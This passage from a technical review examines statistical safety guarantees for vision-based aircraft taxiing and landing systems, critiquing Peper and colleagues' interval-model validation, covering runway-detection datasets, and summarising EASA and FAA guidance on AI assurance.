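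A smaller α gives wider ranges, which are more likely to contain a new environment's probabilities. But the model checker then takes the worst case over wider ranges, which lowers the guaranteed safety.

### The waypoint and the mountain car

Peper and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated agent that moves towards a waypoint across a square field, 12 units on a side. The agent has to come within 2 units of the waypoint in 100 steps without hitting the barriers on two sides. Random noise in the waypoint's estimated position takes the place of a camera and vision network. The model had 576 tiles, with 200 estimates in each.

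At α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.69 from the corner farthest from the waypoint and 0.84 from the nearest of the ten starting positions. These bounds are very cautious, since the agent succeeded in all 4,000 runs simulated without any change to the environment. The width of the tiles made an enormous difference:

| Tile width | Guaranteed success | Agreement with new data |
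|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

The last row conflicts with the other results, which also used tiles 0.5 wide and gave bounds of 0.69 to 0.84. A third figure, 0.58, appears as the lower limit in the validation experiment. Different starting positions or noise levels might explain the differences, but the paper gives no reason.

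For the validation experiment, the team added a constant offset to the estimates and recorded 1,000 runs at each setting.

| Offset | Runs that succeeded | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| None (four datasets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 to 3.00 (ten settings) | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.00 |

A threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups perfectly. However, the offsets are so large that the agent aims at a point outside the target circle. The team left out smaller offsets because it could not be sure whether those environments still fitted the model. Engineers most need a check for moderate changes, such as a bias that reduces success from 100 to 90 percent.

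The second test, the mountain car problem, does use a vision network. A car with a weak engine starts in a valley and has to drive back and forth until it has enough speed to climb out. The network estimates the car's position from an image with added pixel noise, while the controller receives the exact velocity. The car has to reach position 0.45 within 200 steps. Building the model required 1,008 tiles with 100 images each and took about five minutes on a laptop.

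The paper names two verified starting states, each with a guaranteed success probability of 0.9991. In one, the car is at position 0.2 with a velocity of 0.07, the highest the problem allows, and in the other it is at position 0.3 with a velocity of 0.06. In both, the car is already climbing the final slope fast. Under the benchmark's standard equations of motion, it reaches the goal from either state within four steps even if the controller pushes it backwards every time, so neither result depends on the vision network. A useful test would start in the valley, where the controller has to time its pushes correctly.

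The validation data for the car came from 50 episodes with the same pixel noise as the training data. The paper shows example images with more noise, on which the position error rises from 0.25 to 0.58, but does not report a validation run on them. It therefore has no experiment that tests a vision network in a changed environment.

### One figure for hundreds of states

The calculation gives a separate agreement probability for each state tile. Peper and colleagues summarise them by the median, which ignores how bad the worst tiles are. In a model with 576 tiles, 287 could have an agreement probability of zero without affecting the median. This matters for failures like TaxiNet's at the runway intersection, which came from starting positions covering only 7.5 percent of the runway's length. If a new airport had such an intersection and otherwise matched the old one, the median would hardly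 change.

The team chose the median because the minimum is often uninformative. A tile that occurs only once or twice in the new data has a posterior close to the uniform prior, which rarely falls within all the ranges, so its agreement is close to zero even if the environment hasn't changed.

The minimum is too optimistic for the theorem, although the paper describes it as conservative. The theorem requires the error rates in all tiles to lie within their ranges at once. Because the method treats the tiles as independent, the probability of this is the product of all the agreement values, which can be far below the smallest one. If each of the 576 tiles had an agreement of 99 percent, the product would be only 0.3 percent. For a product of 95 percent, each tile would need about 99.99 percent. The reported values of 0.65 to 0.78 are medians, so they cannot serve as the 1 − γ in the guarantee.

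The product is lower than necessary, because a run crosses only some of the tiles. If only 40 tiles could affect the result, 99 percent agreement in each would give 67 percent overall. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating validation on the states with the most probability in the safety calculation, which would help with both the missing data and the hidden failures.

The original model's confidence level has a similar gap. As printed, the algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles, so for the mountain car, up to about 50 of the 1,008 tiles could be expected to have a range that misses a true rate. Making the confidence level hold for all tiles at once would widen a typical range by about 60 percent. The algorithm also creates ranges only for estimates that occurred in the data. If an error affects 3 percent of the images in a tile, there is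 about a 5 percent chance that it won't occur in a sample of 100, and the model would then treat it as impossible.

When the new data come from whole runs, the Bayesian update wrongly treats neighbouring images in a run as independent. A team that has recorded 1,000 runs in the new environment can instead count the failures directly. If there are none, the failure rate there is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, a far stronger result than the model's guarantee of 58 percent success. The interval model is worthwhile when the team wants results for other starting states or requirements, or when it can photograph the new runway from known positions but is not yet allowed to let the system steer.

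### From rendered runways to real ones

Moving from a simulator to a real camera also changes the environment, and most of the systems in the earlier sections have not yet made that move. The best-developed tests concern aircraft landing, where a network first has to find the runway in the image.

*LARD* (2023), a public dataset of landing images, tests two kinds of change in separate tasks. One task uses synthetic images like those used for training, but of runways the network has never seen. Another uses real footage from commercial aircraft, after training on synthetic images of the same runways. Both changes occur at once when a network trained only on synthetic images is used at a new airport, so good results on each task separately would not be enough to show that it works there. The main task also includes only runways that are fully visible and have the painted stripes that mark the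 threshold.

Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, trained standard object detectors on images from a commercial flight simulator and a few labelled real ones. The detectors were accurate on real images. The team also tested them on night images, which were missing from the real training data, and found that a customised method for adapting the network to the new kind of image helped. This is encouraging for conditions that are expensive or dangerous to photograph, but because training included some real images, it does not show that rendered images alone are enough.

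A detection score gives little information about how far the aircraft would be from the centre line. Benchmarks often count a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size shifted sideways by a third of the runway's width just meets this standard, and on a runway 45 m wide that shift is an error of 15 m.

To apply a closed-loop guarantee to a real runway, a team would need to measure the perception errors in metres and degrees for each state and condition, using ground truth from instruments that do not depend on the camera. The number of independent approaches limits what such a test can show. With one image from each of 300 approaches, the conformance rate has a margin of 7 percentage points at 95 percent confidence.

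Results from different landing systems are also hard to compare. According to *LARD 2.0*, earlier work typically relied on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely described the operational design domain in detail.

### What EASA asks for

The European regulator, EASA, has gone furthest in asking for evidence about operating conditions. One of the anticipated ways to comply with its current guidance, a concept paper, is "coverage of the whole ODD [operational design domain] by the test data set" with the necessary completeness and representativeness, as quoted in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking how much data each contains, but does not say how small the boxes should be or how much data is enough. Werner (2026),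 in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, likewise finds little guidance on turning assumptions about operation into requirements for the network and its data.

The number of boxes grows very quickly. The VerifAI tests of TaxiNet used six parameters. A fairly coarse division would use 100 m steps for distance, 1 m steps for offset, 5-degree steps for heading, one-hour steps for time of day, six cloud types and four levels of rain. That makes about 1.1 million combinations at a single airport. At 100 images per combination, the team would need 110 million.

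Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose a procedure for reducing this number. An engineer first merges related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. The engineer then removes combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety, and divides the rest into boxes, with finer divisions where a parameter is more critical. Coverage is complete when every remaining box contains at least one tested case. Until then, the procedure lists the empty boxes for the team to test. For a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, the procedure cut the number of boxes by roughly 60 percent.

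The system in that case study receives numbers such as altitude and vertical speed, not images. The procedure is harder to apply to a system that uses a camera, because it works only for parameters with a natural order. Time of day can be represented by brightness, but the markings at different airports have no obvious order.

Stefani and colleagues stress that covering a box does not guarantee correct behaviour in it. After one correct estimate in a box, the error rate there could still be as high as 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The tiles in Peper's method are boxes of the same kind, and the interval for each tile shows how much its data can support. A regulator could ask for a maximum interval width in each box instead of a single case, though this would take many more images.

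EASA (2026) set out the questions it considers useful for other authorities in a paper for a conference in September 2026. They include:

- What are the boundaries of the intended operational domain, and what should the system not be used for?
- How did the applicant select and label the data, and are they representative?
- Does the validation evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions?
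- How will the operator detect performance degradation and data drift after deployment?

Finally, conditions can change after approval, for example when markings are repainted or the camera ages. To see whether such changes matter, a team could regularly repeat the agreement check on new labelled images, keeping the results for each state separate.

These documents are not yet binding rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first part of a two-stage proposal. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The second issue covers systems that assist people or act under human oversight, which would include Boeing's design for taxiing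 with a supervising pilot. The draft third issue extends the guidance to systems that operate with no person present.

### The FAA's approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes between learned AI, whose parameters stay fixed after training, and learning AI, which continues to change in use. All the taxiing networks in the earlier sections are learned AI. Unmanned Airspace quotes the agency as saying that designers can establish the safety of learned AI during design and validation, and that monitoring in service then becomes part of the aircraft's ordinary continuous safety programme. The choice of validation data is therefore especially important, because the accepted network does not adapt if conditions change.

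The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for developing assurance methods. It attributes the difficulty of assuring AI to the lack of the engineering principles that guide conventional design. The FAA's (2024) slides presenting the roadmap call for using as much existing regulation as possible and proceeding in small steps, such as gaining early experience with small uncrewed aircraft.

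Industry is working on a standard that both regulators could use. As of August 2025, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish ARP6983/ED-324, its guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning, in June 2026. A report from that June in the US transport department's repository, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still recommended developing new AI-specific standards and certification processes, though it covers research that ended in September 2024. It also calls for more work on monitoring these systems in real time.
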